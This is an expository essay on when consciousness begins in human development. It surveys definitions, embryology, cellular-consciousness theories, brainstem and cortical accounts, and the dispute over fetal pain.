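# When consciousness begins in development, and whether it can begin by degrees

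## What the question asks, and the terms needed to ask it

Every conscious adult was once a fertilised egg, a single cell with no nerves or sense organs. The adult has experiences, such as feeling pain, seeing colours and dreaming, and hardly anyone believes that the egg had any. Researchers who study the onset of consciousness want to know when experience first occurs and what sort of change brings it about. Neuroscientists and psychologists look for the brain structures and responses that might go with it, while philosophers ask what would count as a start. The answer matters in medicine. Until the 1980s, according to the entry on infant consciousness in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many clinicians thought that newborns could not consciously feel pain, and surgeons operated on them without anaesthesia.

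Tracing one life backwards shows the problem. A woman of thirty has a headache. At ten she could have described one, and at two she could at least cry and point to a sore knee, though she no longer remembers doing so. She also cried on the day she was born, but here people begin to disagree about whether she felt anything. Two months earlier she was a fetus, asleep nearly all the time. Some months before that, her brain had no working link between its outer layer and the rest of her nervous system, and earlier still she had no neurons. (Whether the egg was already *her* is a separate question about identity, and the question about experience does not depend on it.) Each day differs very little from the next. So where, going backwards, does the experience stop? One might name a particular event, hold that it never stops and that even the egg had some experience, or deny that there is any exact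 place where it stops.

### What "conscious" means here

The debate concerns phenomenal consciousness. A creature is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like, for that creature, to be itself or to be in the state it is in. This wording goes back to Thomas Nagel, and it mainly helps people who already have the idea, so Schwitzgebel's *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* defines the term by example. The positive examples are the pain of a headache, a tune imagined in the head, sudden fear after a near-accident on the road, and dreams. The negative examples are the growth of fingernails, the absorption of fats in the gut, a person's knowledge that six times four is twenty-four when they aren't thinking about it, and dreamless sleep as people normally think of it. Phenomenal consciousness is the obvious feature that all the positive examples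 have and all the negative examples lack.

Defining "conscious" by example avoids settling the question of onset by stipulation, as the alternatives would. Schwitzgebel illustrates this with snails, which would be conscious by definition if "conscious" meant "sensitive to stimulation", but not if it meant "able to report one's states through sophisticated introspection". In development, the first definition would put the onset when reactions to touch begin and the second would put it well after birth, but neither would teach us anything about experience. Definition by example does assume that the examples share one real feature, which some philosophers deny.

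Several other things go by the name of consciousness in ordinary speech, and each has its own date in development.

Wakefulness is one of them. A dreamer is asleep and conscious, so experience does not require being awake. It is less clear whether being awake guarantees experience. In *When Does Consciousness Arise in Human Babies?* (Scientific American, 2009), the neuroscientist Christof Koch remarks that a healthy newborn is plainly awake, eyes open, wriggling and crying, but that this doesn't settle whether it feels pain or sees red. In *When does consciousness arise?* (2026), Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull trace consciousness to the brainstem and think it begins before birth, but they also hold that arousal alone does not amount to experience.

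Responsiveness causes more trouble, because it is most of what anyone can observe in a fetus. In *Can We Talk About Fetal Consciousness?*, Reissland (2026) defines consciousness behaviourally, as awareness (the capacity to register sensory input), cognition and volition. She cites ultrasound studies in which fetuses between 24 and 36 weeks of gestation increasingly opened their mouths before the hand arrived instead of after it touched. By her definition, such movements point to "elements of conscious states". They may well, but whether the fetus is conscious in the phenomenal sense remains open, because a movement can be well timed without anyone feeling it. In *Borderline consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2023) gives the fine adjustments that keep an adult balanced while walking as an example of a process that isn't experienced. An image flashed for a few milliseconds and then masked can also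 influence what an adult does next without the adult seeing it.

Self-consciousness, the awareness of oneself as oneself, probably comes later than experience. At about 18 to 24 months, children start to notice in a mirror that someone has put a red spot on their face, but few people think that a one-year-old with an earache feels nothing. *A survey of views about infant consciousness* (Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, 2026) reports that, of 247 people attending two conferences on consciousness, 49% placed the start of self-consciousness at around six months or later, while only 6% placed the start of consciousness that late. Some theories, however, hold that any experience requires a kind of self-monitoring, and Schwitzgebel deliberately leaves his definition open on this point.

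Intelligence is easier to separate from consciousness. Sal-Sarria and colleagues point out that a smartphone is intelligent in some ways but feels nothing, and that people in the late stages of dementia may keep most of their emotional experience even though their intelligence is very limited. Likewise, a newborn could be in pain even if it understands almost nothing.

### Dates in a pregnancy

Obstetricians count gestational age from the start of the mother's last menstrual period, because women usually notice a period but can't easily tell when fertilisation happens. Fertilisation generally follows about two weeks later, so gestational age is about two weeks more than the embryo's actual age, and there is no embryo in the first two "weeks of pregnancy".

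| Event | Time since fertilisation | Gestational age |
|---|---|---|
| Fertilisation | 0 | 2 weeks |
| Implantation in the lining of the womb | about 6 to 10 days | about 3 weeks |
| Gastrulation (the embryo forms its basic layers of tissue) | about 14 to 21 days | 4 to 5 weeks |
| Neural tube (the forerunner of the brain and spinal cord) forms and closes | about 18 to 27 days | about 4½ to 6 weeks |
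| First neurons in the future cortex | about 26 to 33 days | just under 6 to 7 weeks |
| First thalamocortical connections (fibres linking the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, with the cortex, its outer layer) | about 22 to 24 weeks | about 24 to 26 weeks |
| Birth at full term | about 38 weeks | about 40 weeks |

These dates are approximate, and the sources differ by some days even about the early ones. *Pediatric Brain Maturation and Migration Disorders* puts the folding that forms the neural tube at 18 to 23 days after conception, with the last opening closed by day 26. *The Challenging Pathway of Treatment for Neurogenesis Impairment in Down Syndrome*, also the source of the gastrulation dates, says the tube begins to form on days 20 to 27. In *The first neurons of the human cerebral cortex*, Bystron, Rakic and colleagues report neurons in the embryonic forebrain even before the tube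 had fully closed, whereas *Neurogenesis in primates versus rodents and the value of non-human primate models* gives about day 33 for the earliest neurons in the wall of the future cortex. Thalamocortical connections form at around week 25 of gestation, according to *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness*. Koch says the system they belong to begins to be in place between weeks 24 and 28.

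Confusing the two ways of counting produces larger errors than these. Sal-Sarria and colleagues date the neural tube to "3–4 weeks of gestation", which matches the embryological dates only if counted from fertilisation. The gestational age would be five to six weeks, so the two-week difference is about a third of the pregnancy at that stage.

Expert opinion about the onset clusters around the lower rows of the table. In the survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, 44% of respondents chose the period from about 24 weeks of gestation until birth. Another 13% chose an earlier time in pregnancy, 10% chose birth itself, 13% the first six months after birth and 6% a later time, while 14% took no position or gave some other answer. A little over a fifth of the people registered for the two conferences replied, and they were self-selected. The figures are a fair guide to what interested academics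 think, but they are not evidence about fetuses. They fit the remark by Bayne, Frohlich and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in the cradle*, that there is no received view.

### Four questions in one

Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because "When does consciousness begin?" can mean at least four things:

1. When does the capacity for consciousness exist?
2. When does the creature first exercise that capacity?
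3. When could anyone know that it is conscious?
4. Is there an exact fact about when consciousness starts?

Koch's account of the fetus shows how long a capacity for consciousness might exist before it is first exercised. Much of the circuitry that he thinks consciousness needs is in place by the third trimester. But the fetus spends about 95% of late pregnancy asleep, under low oxygen pressure and sedating substances from the placenta and its own body, and Koch wagers that it experiences nothing until birth wakes it. If so, a capacity present at 28 weeks would go unused for about three months. He could be wrong, since one of the fetus's two sleep states resembles the sleep in which adults often dream. In that case, the fetus might first exercise the capacity well before birth, but the capacity would still begin at the same time.

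A sleeping adult has the capacity for consciousness in the sense that the brain is already built and only has to wake up. A fertilised egg has it in the much weaker sense that it may grow into something with such a brain. This report uses "capacity" only in the stronger sense, and "onset" for the first time a creature exercises that capacity by being phenomenally conscious. Published claims are often about capacity rather than onset. *New research sheds fresh light on the mystery of infant consciousness*, a summary of the 2023 review by one of its co-authors, describes the brain as "likely capable of conscious experiences" by birth, which is compatible with an onset before, during or after delivery.

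The date at which anyone could know that a baby is conscious is also distinct from the date at which consciousness begins. Frohlich and Bayne (2024) looked for a period at which many different markers, meaning responses or brain patterns that track consciousness in adults, all point the same way. They conclude that babies are probably conscious by five months, and possibly sooner, which leaves open when consciousness begins. Similarly, a doctor who finds a tooth at a check-up knows that it has come through but may not know when. In the survey, 186 people said that newborns are typically conscious, but only 164 dated the start of consciousness to birth or earlier, a small sign of the same gap between knowing that a baby is conscious and knowing when consciousness began.

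Even a complete second-by-second record of every cell in a developing brain, together with the correct theory of consciousness, might not single out a first conscious moment. Schwitzgebel observes that human development could have contained a visible moment when consciousness begins, with behaviour and brain activity changing all at once, but that there is no evidence of one. Even birth takes time. There could still be an exact moment, since a sharp change in experience might accompany a very small change in the brain, but nobody can take one for granted merely because the question begins with "when". Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers offered their respondents only broad periods and "agnostic/other", so a person who thinks consciousness arrives late in pregnancy, but at no exact time, could tick the same box as a person who thinks it arrives at a precise second.

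### Borderline cases

Philosophers discuss the idea of a start with no exact moment in terms of borderline cases, and their stock example is baldness. A man with no hair is bald and a man with a full head of hair is not, but between them are men of whom it is neither determinately true nor determinately false that they are bald. Counting every hair on such a man's head would not settle the question. (Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, think that baldness begins at an exact number of hairs and that no one can find out what it is.) A term or property that can have borderline cases is vague. Being exactly equal to four is sharp rather than vague, because even 3.999 is definitely not equal to four.

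Baldness is also a yes-or-no property with a graded basis. People are called bald or not bald, but this depends on how much hair they have, which varies in small steps. Brains grow in small steps too. If consciousness depends on some feature of the brain in the way that baldness depends on hair, a developing human might pass through a stage at which it is neither determinately conscious nor determinately not conscious.

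At that stage, called borderline consciousness, it is unsettled whether there is any experience at all. Two more familiar conditions are easy to confuse with it. One is dim experience, such as a toothache so faint that the person barely notices it. This is still definitely experience, since, as Schwitzgebel puts it, "even a dim light is a light". The other is experience with blurred content. A person can picture a speckled hen without picturing any particular number of speckles. It is then unsettled how many speckles the image has, but the person is definitely having an experience.

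Waking from dreamless sleep may include a borderline case of consciousness. Schwitzgebel's *On the Apparent Inconceivability of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021) places the borderline case, if there is one, just before the groggy minute in which the sleeper wonders what day it is. The sleeper feels groggy during that minute and so is already conscious, but just before it, it is neither quite right to say that they are having confused experiences nor quite right to say that they are not. Similarly, a fetus at 26 weeks might be in a state of which neither "conscious" nor "not conscious" is determinately true. This would differ from having faint sensations, or sensations that blend touch and sound, because a fetus with either would simply be conscious. Nobody can imagine from the inside what a borderline state would be like, since there is nothing determinate that it would be like, and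 philosophers disagree about whether this counts against the possibility of such states.

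## Could a fertilised egg or an early embryo be conscious?

Fertilisation is the earliest onset anyone could propose. Nobody has seen a sign of feeling in an egg, so the case for this depends on more general claims about living cells. Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, argues that chemistry does not become mind at any particular point as an egg grows into an adult. The psychologist Arthur Reber and the plant biologist František Baluška go further and hold that every living cell is conscious.

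### Levin's continuum

In *Understanding the Collective Intelligence of Cells*, a talk at the University of Hertfordshire, Levin says that each of his listeners was once an egg cell, "a little pile of chemicals". He describes the path from there to a thinking adult as slow, with no "magic lightning flash" that turns physics and chemistry into a mind. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin (2022) sees no plausible reason to think that an embryo without true preferences changes sharply into an animal that has them. He adds that bioengineers could build a smooth series of intermediate forms between any creature with a given mental capacity and any creature without it. He therefore treats a continuum as the default. He thinks anyone who believes that consciousness arrives suddenly should name a bodily change that brings it and that can't be broken down into smaller changes.

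Most of the argument concerns cognition, which Levin defines by function as the processing between perception and action that lets a system draw on its past and anticipate what comes next. It includes learning, solving problems and pursuing goals. He uses "goal" in the control engineer's sense, in which a system has a goal if it compares its present state with a set point and acts to reduce the difference, as a thermostat does. He doesn't apply these terms to everything. He sees no use in saying that a thermos flask knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold, because ordinary thermodynamics already explains all that it does.

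An early embryo does pursue goals in this sense. If an experimenter cuts one in half, each half grows into a complete twin. Cells coordinate this growth partly by electricity. Ion channels, which are proteins in the cell's membrane, let charged atoms through and so create a voltage across it. Gap junctions, tiny channels between neighbouring cells, let the voltage of one cell influence the next. Neurons use the same kinds of channels but signal much faster. In frog embryos, Levin's group has used voltage-sensitive dyes to show a voltage pattern that marks where the eyes and mouth will form. The pattern appears before the genes that shape the face switch on.

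His group's experiments on planarians, flatworms that regrow missing parts, show what such a pattern can do. If someone cuts off the head and tail of an ordinary planarian, the middle piece reliably grows one head and one tail. The researchers used drugs that act on the ion channels or gap junctions to give both ends of a normal worm the voltage typical of a head end. The worm still had one head, but when they cut off its head and tail, the middle piece grew a head at each end. They then removed both heads and left the remaining piece in plain water. It grew two heads again, and did so each time they cut it. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration*, a review of this work, reports that briefly blocking the gap junctions in one species caused the same change, which lasted long after the drug had left the worms' tissues. The researchers had not edited the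 worms' genes, and they could also switch the pattern back, after which the worms regrew one head.

Levin calls the voltage pattern a memory because it is stable, can be rewritten, and can differ from the worm's current body. The experiment is good evidence that tissue can store a plan for the body outside its DNA sequence, and that cells build towards that plan. It doesn't show whether the middle piece of a worm feels anything while it regrows a head, and Levin doesn't claim to have tested this. In his 2023 paper *Bioelectric networks*, he says he is intentionally leaving first-person consciousness out of the discussion.

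Levin suggests "provisionally" that consciousness too comes in degrees, because it depends on bodies and bodies change gradually. He thinks there may be no true zero on the scale, since even particles seem to have some minimal goal-directedness. This is close to panpsychism, though Levin thinks that how much consciousness a system has depends on its organisation. He also doubts that anyone can say anything definitive about consciousness from the outside.

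Nearly everyone would accept that an egg becomes an adult gradually, but it doesn't follow that the egg already has a little experience. A child comes to speak French gradually, with no first moment of speaking it, yet nobody infers that the embryo spoke a little French. Levin can fairly ask those who think experience starts suddenly to say what change starts it, but this doesn't count against the view that experience develops gradually from none at all. To conclude that the egg has experience, he also needs the claim that experience accompanies the kind of goal-directed activity that cells display. He offers this claim as part of his framework, and the evidence from worms doesn't directly support it.

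### Reber and Baluška on conscious cells

In *The CBC theory and its entailments* (2023), Reber, Miller, Baluška and a colleague explicitly make the stronger claim that all living things, and only living things, are conscious. They call their theory the "cellular basis of consciousness". Much of their evidence comes from bacteria and other prokaryotes, the simplest single-celled organisms. They credit these with associative learning (learning to connect one stimulus with another), stable memories, and the ability to find routes, make decisions and anticipate events. Bacterial colonies also show what they call a primitive altruism, in which some cells put themselves at risk to support others in distress. They find it inconceivable that "dumb" mechanisms run by genes could do all this, since each skill would have had to evolve separately.

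Reber and colleagues also pose what they call the emergentist's dilemma. If birds were the first creatures with experience, their immediate ancestors had none, and somebody ought to explain how neurons brought about the change. Reber and colleagues avoid this by placing sentience at the origin of life, but they admit that they face a dilemma of their own, since they have to explain how chemistry produced the first sentient cell. They look for the answer in how the cell's internal skeleton, its membrane with its receptors, and its exchanges with its surroundings work together. In *Biomolecular Basis of Cellular Consciousness via Subcellular Nanobrains*, Baluška, Miller and Reber (2021) also stress that the membrane is electrically excitable.

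If every living cell is conscious, as Reber and colleagues propose, then the fertilised egg is conscious, but so were the egg and the sperm before they met, and so is every white blood cell in an adult. Fertilisation would then have no special importance. Experience would have passed down an unbroken line of cells from the first living things, and no human life would include a change from no experience to some. At some point, the experiences of many cells would still have to become the experience of one human being. Reber and colleagues describe a human mind as an aggregation of cellular consciousnesses, but they leave the question of how cells unite to future research, so their theory does little to show when a baby first feels pain.

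Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024) reply in *Cell consciousness* that the list of capacities is exaggerated. A swimming bacterium finds its way by comparing the chemicals around it now with those of a moment ago. A few molecular reactions fully explain this behaviour, and biologists can describe them with fairly simple differential equations. Robinson and colleagues also find no convincing evidence that prokaryotes learn by association. Some bacteria do respond to one change as if they expected another, for instance where oxygen and temperature tend to vary together, but this response evolved through natural selection over many generations and was not learned by any individual bacterium.

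Reber and colleagues ask why plants should be sensitive to substances that block pain if they don't feel any. Critics reply that anaesthetics act on ion channels and other cell parts that plants and animals share, and that plants make such substances mainly to deter the animals that eat them. By the same reasoning, an anaesthetic's effect on an egg cell wouldn't show that the egg had been feeling anything.

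The reply about learning seriously weakens the case for conscious cells, because associative learning was among the more impressive items on the list. The reply about molecular reactions proves less than Robinson and colleagues claim. They say that the equations leave "no place for consciousness", but a full account of a human brain would presumably consist of molecular reactions too, and people are conscious. The chemistry does refute the claim that nobody can conceive of how bacteria could function without experience.

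The emergentist's dilemma is not decisive either. *Neurobiological emergentism*, a 2025 paper, treats sensing as having evolved early, in single cells without nervous systems, and sentience as having evolved later. A developing human could go through a similar sequence within months. This wouldn't explain how a nervous system produces experience, but Reber and colleagues haven't explained how a cell membrane does.

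### From solving problems to having experience

Both lines of thought depend on the same inference when someone applies them to an embryo:

1. The cells of an early embryo solve problems.
2. Whatever solves problems in that way has experience.
3. Therefore the cells of an early embryo have experience.

The evidence from the worms and the split embryos supports the first premise. The conclusion also depends on the second premise, which needs a different kind of support.

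A definition can't settle whether cells are conscious, any more than it can for snails. Reber and colleagues come close to relying on one when they treat "sentience", "cognition" and "consciousness" as loose synonyms. Another way to defend the claim that cells are conscious is to argue that experience best explains what they do. Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues (2021) object in *Debunking a myth* that this argument offers a false choice between rigid, hard-wired reactions and conscious ones. Cells can adjust their behaviour in complicated ways without being conscious.

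That leaves the possibility of a theory on which experience simply consists in the pursuit of goals. Such a theory would license the premise, but it would have to say which goals count. Levin himself treats simple homeostatic circuits, such as thermostats, as the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity. Someone who won't attribute experience to a thermostat has to say what a cell adds, and the extra ingredient, whatever it is, will then be doing the work in the argument. (Integrated information theory attributes some consciousness to very simple systems too, but on other grounds.)

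Adults seem to offer counterexamples to this premise. While a surgical patient is under general anaesthetic, her blood clots, her immune cells attack bacteria and her kidneys balance her salts, yet she feels nothing. Levin thinks that a human being is a patchwork of many consciousnesses, only one of which can usually talk, so the immune cells might have experiences that the patient doesn't share. His view would also answer an objection that Robinson and colleagues repeat, that reflexes and other unconscious processes in the brain would be impossible if every nerve cell were conscious. But it protects the premise by making what a patient feels irrelevant to whether her cells have experiences, so her reports couldn't be evidence for those experiences either.

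A continuum of competence is compatible with experience starting late. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind*, a paper from 2026, places all living things on a single cognitive spectrum. It uses the word "sentience" for cells, but only to describe how they regulate themselves towards what is good for them. It reserves phenomenal consciousness for special forms of organisation, which typically involve a nervous system. A smooth rise in competence from egg to newborn would not show whether experience was present throughout or began along the way, with or without an exact starting point.

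Evidence from people suggests that consciousness begins after fertilisation. Injuries to particular parts of the brain can change or abolish consciousness, and electrical stimulation of the brain can produce sensations. A fertilised egg has no brain or known substitute for one. This evidence doesn't prove that the egg feels nothing, because it comes from creatures with brains and can't rule out a quite different sort of experience in creatures without them. But it is a reason to doubt that the egg feels anything, and nobody has produced a comparable reason to think that it does.

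### Whose experience would it be?

If an eight-cell embryo had experiences, they might belong to the embryo as a whole, or each cell might have its own. In the second case there would be eight subjects of experience, but not yet a human one. An embryo can also split into identical twins for about two weeks after fertilisation. If it felt something on day five and split on day six, it would be unclear which twin had the feeling.

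Smith and Brogaard (2003), in *Sixteen Days*, try to establish when a single human individual first exists. They are concerned with the organism rather than its experience, which they think begins at around the twentieth week. They say an organism must have its own boundary, be a connected whole, and have mechanisms that restore its stability when something disturbs it. The fertilised egg meets these conditions, but it soon divides, and they compare it to an amoeba, which ceases to exist when it splits in two. They view the result as a sticky bundle of cells inside a thin membrane. Up to the eight-cell stage, each cell could still develop into a complete human being.

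Smith and Brogaard conclude that a human individual begins with gastrulation, when cells migrate and fold into layers and the embryo acquires a head end, a front and a back. From then on the embryo can no longer split into twins, and they hold that a human individual can't divide naturally into two things of its own kind. They date this beginning to sixteen days after fertilisation, a gestational age of a little over four weeks, but the date is approximate because sources differ on when gastrulation ends. They also mention rare people who grew from two fertilised cells that fused. If each of those cells was already a human being, each of these people began as two human beings.

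In *Sixteen Days?*, Damschen, Gómez-Lobo and Schönecker (2006) use Smith and Brogaard's own criteria to argue that a human individual begins at fertilisation. They point out that the membrane around the egg stays whole while the cells inside it divide, so the embryo keeps its boundary, unlike a dividing amoeba. The early cells also seem to influence one another. Research on mice suggested that the sperm's entry point helps determine which cells will form the embryo proper and which will form the surrounding tissues. Doctors can also remove a cell for genetic testing without apparent harm to the embryo, which suggests that it can repair itself to some extent.

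On twinning, Damschen and colleagues reply that a stick is potentially two sticks, but it is only one until somebody breaks it. They put identical twins at no more than 0.25% of births, and the other embryos never split. When an embryo does split, they allow for three possibilities: one twin may bud off from the other, which is the original embryo; there may have been two embryos from about the first division; or the original may cease to exist when the twins begin. They also argue that requiring a human individual to be indivisible assumes what Smith and Brogaard set out to prove.

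The reply about twinning seems right, and Smith and Brogaard had half conceded it by allowing that the individual might exist earlier if human beings, like "amoebae, flatworms, and republics", can have the potential to divide. Their other argument, that the early embryo can't restore its own stability, depends on biology, and Levin's example of the halved embryo counts against it. Half an embryo that reorganises itself into a whole one has recovered from a very large disturbance. Still, their criteria don't lead everyone to an early date. In *Nine months*, Kingma accepts them for the sake of argument but maintains that the fetus is part of the mother, and concludes that a new human organism begins at birth.

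None of these dates marks the onset of consciousness. An organism can exist for weeks without feeling anything, and the ability to divide doesn't exclude feeling, since an animal that reproduced by splitting could feel pain before it split. The dispute does matter to anyone who thinks experience occurs in the first two weeks, because anyone who asks when consciousness begins in a life assumes that it is the life of one creature.

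Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, question whether subjects of experience always come in countable units. They use "subject" to mean a bundle of experiences that someone has together, such as the warmth of tea, its taste and a memory that the taste brings back. The number of bodies doesn't determine the number of subjects in this sense, because one body could in principle contain two separate bundles, or none.

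Schwitzgebel and Nelson borrow a case from the philosopher Luke Roelofs in which two conscious brains are joined, one nerve connection at a time, until there is a single subject. Either the number of subjects changes at one particular connection, or for a while it is neither determinately two nor determinately one. They think a sudden change is implausible because one connection is too small to make so large a difference. Partway through the process, one experience might be unified with a second, and the second with a third, without the first being unified with the third. It would then be arbitrary to say that there was exactly one subject or exactly two.

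The obvious objection is that nobody can imagine what this would be like. They reply that imagining it in the ordinary way would be contradictory, because that means bringing the experiences together in one mind, and in this case the experiences aren't fully together. This answers the objection but doesn't show that such cases occur. Their positive argument assumes that consciousness depends on complex physical processes, and it persuades only those who find a sudden change at one connection hard to believe.

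An embryo that splits into twins would be something like Roelofs's case in reverse. If the embryo were conscious, it might at some stage contain neither exactly one subject nor exactly two, and there might be no answer to which twin had a feeling on day five. That wouldn't show that there had been no feeling. If nothing in an embryo feels anything in its first sixteen days, there are no subjects before or after the split, and twinning raises no puzzle about consciousness.

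## Brain events proposed as the start, from the first neurons to birth

The embryo has its first neurons by about seven weeks of gestation. If experience requires a nervous system, it can't begin much earlier than this, but hardly anyone thinks it begins so soon. An adult in dreamless sleep has billions of working neurons and feels nothing, so neurons alone aren't enough. They have to be connected or active in some particular way, and researchers disagree about which way matters. Some tie the start of experience to the brainstem, which develops first. Others think it starts when signals from the body reach the cortex or the temporary tissue beneath it, or when the cortex becomes continuously active. Some think a fetus feels nothing until birth.

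### The brainstem, from about 7 weeks

The brainstem joins the spinal cord to the rest of the brain and controls breathing and heartbeat. Sal-Sarria and colleagues think that the most basic kind of experience consists of feelings such as hunger, pain and being too cold, and that two systems centred in the upper brainstem produce it.

One is the ascending reticular activating system, a loose network of more than two dozen clusters of neurons that sends chemicals such as noradrenaline and serotonin up to the thalamus and cortex. In the mid-twentieth century, Moruzzi and Magoun stimulated this network in cats and saw the cortex switch to the electrical activity typical of wakefulness. Damage to the network caused coma. The other structure is the periaqueductal gray, a column of tissue around a fluid-filled canal in the midbrain, which brings together signals about pain, threats and the state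 of the internal organs. Large lesions on both sides of it abolish nearly every behavioural sign of consciousness in several species of mammal. Damage confined to it can also leave an animal awake but with an "affective blank stare". Sal-Sarria and colleagues conclude that the network keeps a creature awake and that the periaqueductal gray adds feeling to its wakefulness.

Neurons that make serotonin appear in the brainstem at about 7 weeks and gather into recognisable clusters by 10 to 12 weeks. Between 8 and 12 weeks, fibres start to spread towards the thalamus and cortex from the locus coeruleus, the brain's main source of noradrenaline. Spontaneous electrical activity in the brainstem increases at 12 to 15 weeks, and by 19 weeks the periaqueductal gray has receptors for opioids, serotonin and several other substances. The arousal network connects to the thalamus and cortex between 20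 and 28 weeks. By 28 weeks, about twenty weeks after the first neurons appear, the system is working and the fetus alternates regularly between active and quiet sleep.

Sal-Sarria and colleagues find no behavioural evidence of mental activity before week 12 and only weak evidence of any kind by week 15. They think the structures that consciousness needs are convincingly present at 23 to 28 weeks, but they do not strongly claim that the fetus feels anything then. They describe consciousness as unfolding along a continuum, but say that if they had to name a period for its origin, they would choose the third trimester, from week 28 onwards.

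The lesions show that consciousness depends on the brainstem, but not that the brainstem produces it. The arousal network activates the cortex, so we would expect damage to the network to cause a coma even if experience happens in the cortex. The blank stare is harder to explain this way, because the animal is still awake. However, the periaqueductal gray also controls crying out, fleeing and freezing, so an animal without it might be unable to show what it feels.

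It is also unclear why the theory should place the onset in the third trimester. If the upper brainstem is enough for feeling, and its parts are already signalling at 19 weeks, the onset could come at 20 weeks as easily as at 30. Part of the case for the later date is that by then sleep and waking cycles are well organised and the cortex is more responsive, but the cortex's responsiveness ought to matter less if feeling doesn't require a cortex. Sal-Sarria and colleagues hold that consciousness requires the two brainstem structures to be connected with each other, but they acknowledge that researchers have hardly explored how this connection develops in the fetus, so the date that matters most to the theory is unknown.

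They do have a good answer to the objection that a fetus can't be conscious because most of its cortex's nerve fibres still lack myelin, the fatty insulation that speeds up signals. In adults, too, many of the signals behind bodily feelings travel along slow fibres with little or no myelin.

### Children with almost no cortex

If the brainstem can produce feelings by itself, a child without a cortex might be conscious. Children with hydranencephaly are close to a test case. In this condition, a sac of fluid replaces all or almost all of the brain's two hemispheres (Pavone, Praticò and colleagues, 2014, *Hydranencephaly*), but the midbrain is usually unharmed. The outlook is poor, though some of these children live for years.

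*The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* quotes an account of them by the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker. Merker cites a study by Shewmon and colleagues, who assessed four such children in near-ideal conditions and judged all four to be conscious by the ordinary standards of neurological examination. According to Sal-Sarria and colleagues, the children had musical preferences, responded to pain and could tell familiar people from strangers. Merker then joined an internet group for parents and carers and read more than 26,000 of their messages. In 2004 he spent a week with five of the families and filmed four hours of the behaviour of the children, who were between ten months and five years old. His impressions agreed with those of Shewmon and colleagues.

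This is the best evidence for the view that feeling doesn't need a cortex. Few people who watched a child smile at her mother and stiffen at a stranger would be comfortable saying that she felt nothing. But a neurological examination tests responsiveness, and the dispute is about whether such children can respond without feeling. The sample is also small, and the children's families gave them unusually devoted care.

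Some of these children may have more cortex than the description suggests. *Hydranencephaly in Neonate With Prenatal Exposure to Alcohol During Pregnancy*, a case report, notes that part of the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, sometimes survives, and that the thalamus is usually intact. The children's brains have also had months or years to adapt to the loss. So even if a three-year-old with hydranencephaly is conscious, the brainstem of a 20-week fetus, which hasn't had that time to adapt, may not yet produce feelings.

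Evidence from adults is mixed on whether consciousness depends on the cortex. *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* describes a patient in whom an infection had destroyed both sides of the insula, a fold of cortex that is the seat of subjective feeling according to one theory. When asked about having a sense of self, the patient answered "Yes, I do" and joked about brain transplants. The paper notes that this is evidence only against the insula theory, because the patient still had the rest of the cortex. However, *The autonomic nervous system and the brainstem* reports that damage to different areas of the cortex can produce the same absence of conscious responses, which suggests that consciousness in adults depends heavily on the cortex as a whole. Neither finding necessarily applies to infants, because an adult's brainstem has worked with a cortex all its life.

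Specialists remain divided over the main neural basis of infant consciousness. In a survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers that allowed more than one answer, 42% of respondents chose the sensory cortex, 28% systems below the cortex and 22% the frontal cortex. "Agnostic/other" was also chosen by 42%.

### The subplate and the dispute about early fetal pain

The subplate, a temporary layer beneath the cortex, receives signals from the senses before the cortex can. Fibres from the thalamus grow into the subplate and stay there for weeks before they continue into the cortical plate, which becomes most of the mature cortex. *The fetal pain paradox* (Thill, 2023) dates the first fibres' arrival in the subplate to 12 to 15 weeks. By the middle of pregnancy the subplate is four times as thick as the cortical plate, and it largely disappears between three months before term and three months after.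 Older studies put the fibres' arrival later. *Evidences of emerging pain consciousness during prenatal development* (Falsaperla, Collotta and colleagues, 2022) lists one that gives 20 to 22 weeks and another that gives 18 to 26.

The subplate is prominent in large part because Stuart Derbyshire, a psychologist who studies pain, changed his mind. Derbyshire (2008), in *Fetal pain*, was confident that a fetus feels no pain at any stage, because it is psychologically immature and chemicals in the womb inhibit its brain. He had once suggested that a response properly called pain requires about twelve months of development after birth. In 2020 he and John Bockmann, with whom he disagrees about the morality of abortion, argued that pain might be possible from as early as 12 weeks.

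They argue first that the need for a cortex has been overstated, since some people with severe damage to the areas usually linked to pain still feel it. They add that even if pain does need something like a cortex, the subplate may be enough, because fibres from the thalamus reach it by 12 weeks and may work much as the later connections to the cortex do. In ferrets, sounds activate the subplate in a pattern arranged by pitch, as they do in the mature auditory cortex. Finally, they have a modest kind of pain in mind. In *What we can say about fetal pain*, the slides for a later talk, Derbyshire stresses that whatever the fetus experiences can't be self-conscious or reflective, so it would feel pain without knowing or thinking that it did.

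Salomons and Iannetti (2022), two of the scientists whose research the first part used, replied forcefully in *Fetal pain and its relevance to abortion policy*. The state of Mississippi had by then relied on the 2020 article in the case that overturned the constitutional right to abortion in the United States, claiming, by their account, that fetuses feel pain from 12 weeks after conception (14 weeks of gestation). Their experiments had examined the "pain matrix", a set of brain areas that become active when people are in pain. They explain that these areas also respond to harmless lights and sounds, and to normally painful stimuli even in people who have been unable to feel pain since birth. These results show that activity in the pain matrix isn't sufficient for pain, but they leave open whether anyone could feel pain without those areas.

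Derbyshire and Bockmann had also cited a man who still felt pain after losing much of his insula and anterior cingulate cortex. Salomons and Iannetti reply that he still had other areas of cortex involved in pain, and that researchers tested him almost three decades after his injury, when his brain could have reorganised.

They are clearly right about what their own studies show. But they also claim that a fetus is "incapable of feeling pain" before the cortex develops, and for this they rely on a long-standing consensus. Rebutting a piece of evidence that the cortex is unnecessary does not prove that it is necessary. They also appeal to the complexity of adult pain, which includes its meaning and the worries it brings, and which people learn partly through experience. They allow that a fetus's inability to feel what adults feel "doesn't mean it feels nothing", so the two sides disagree partly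 about what to call pain. Anyone asking when consciousness begins only needs to know whether the fetus feels anything, however simple, when a needle goes in.

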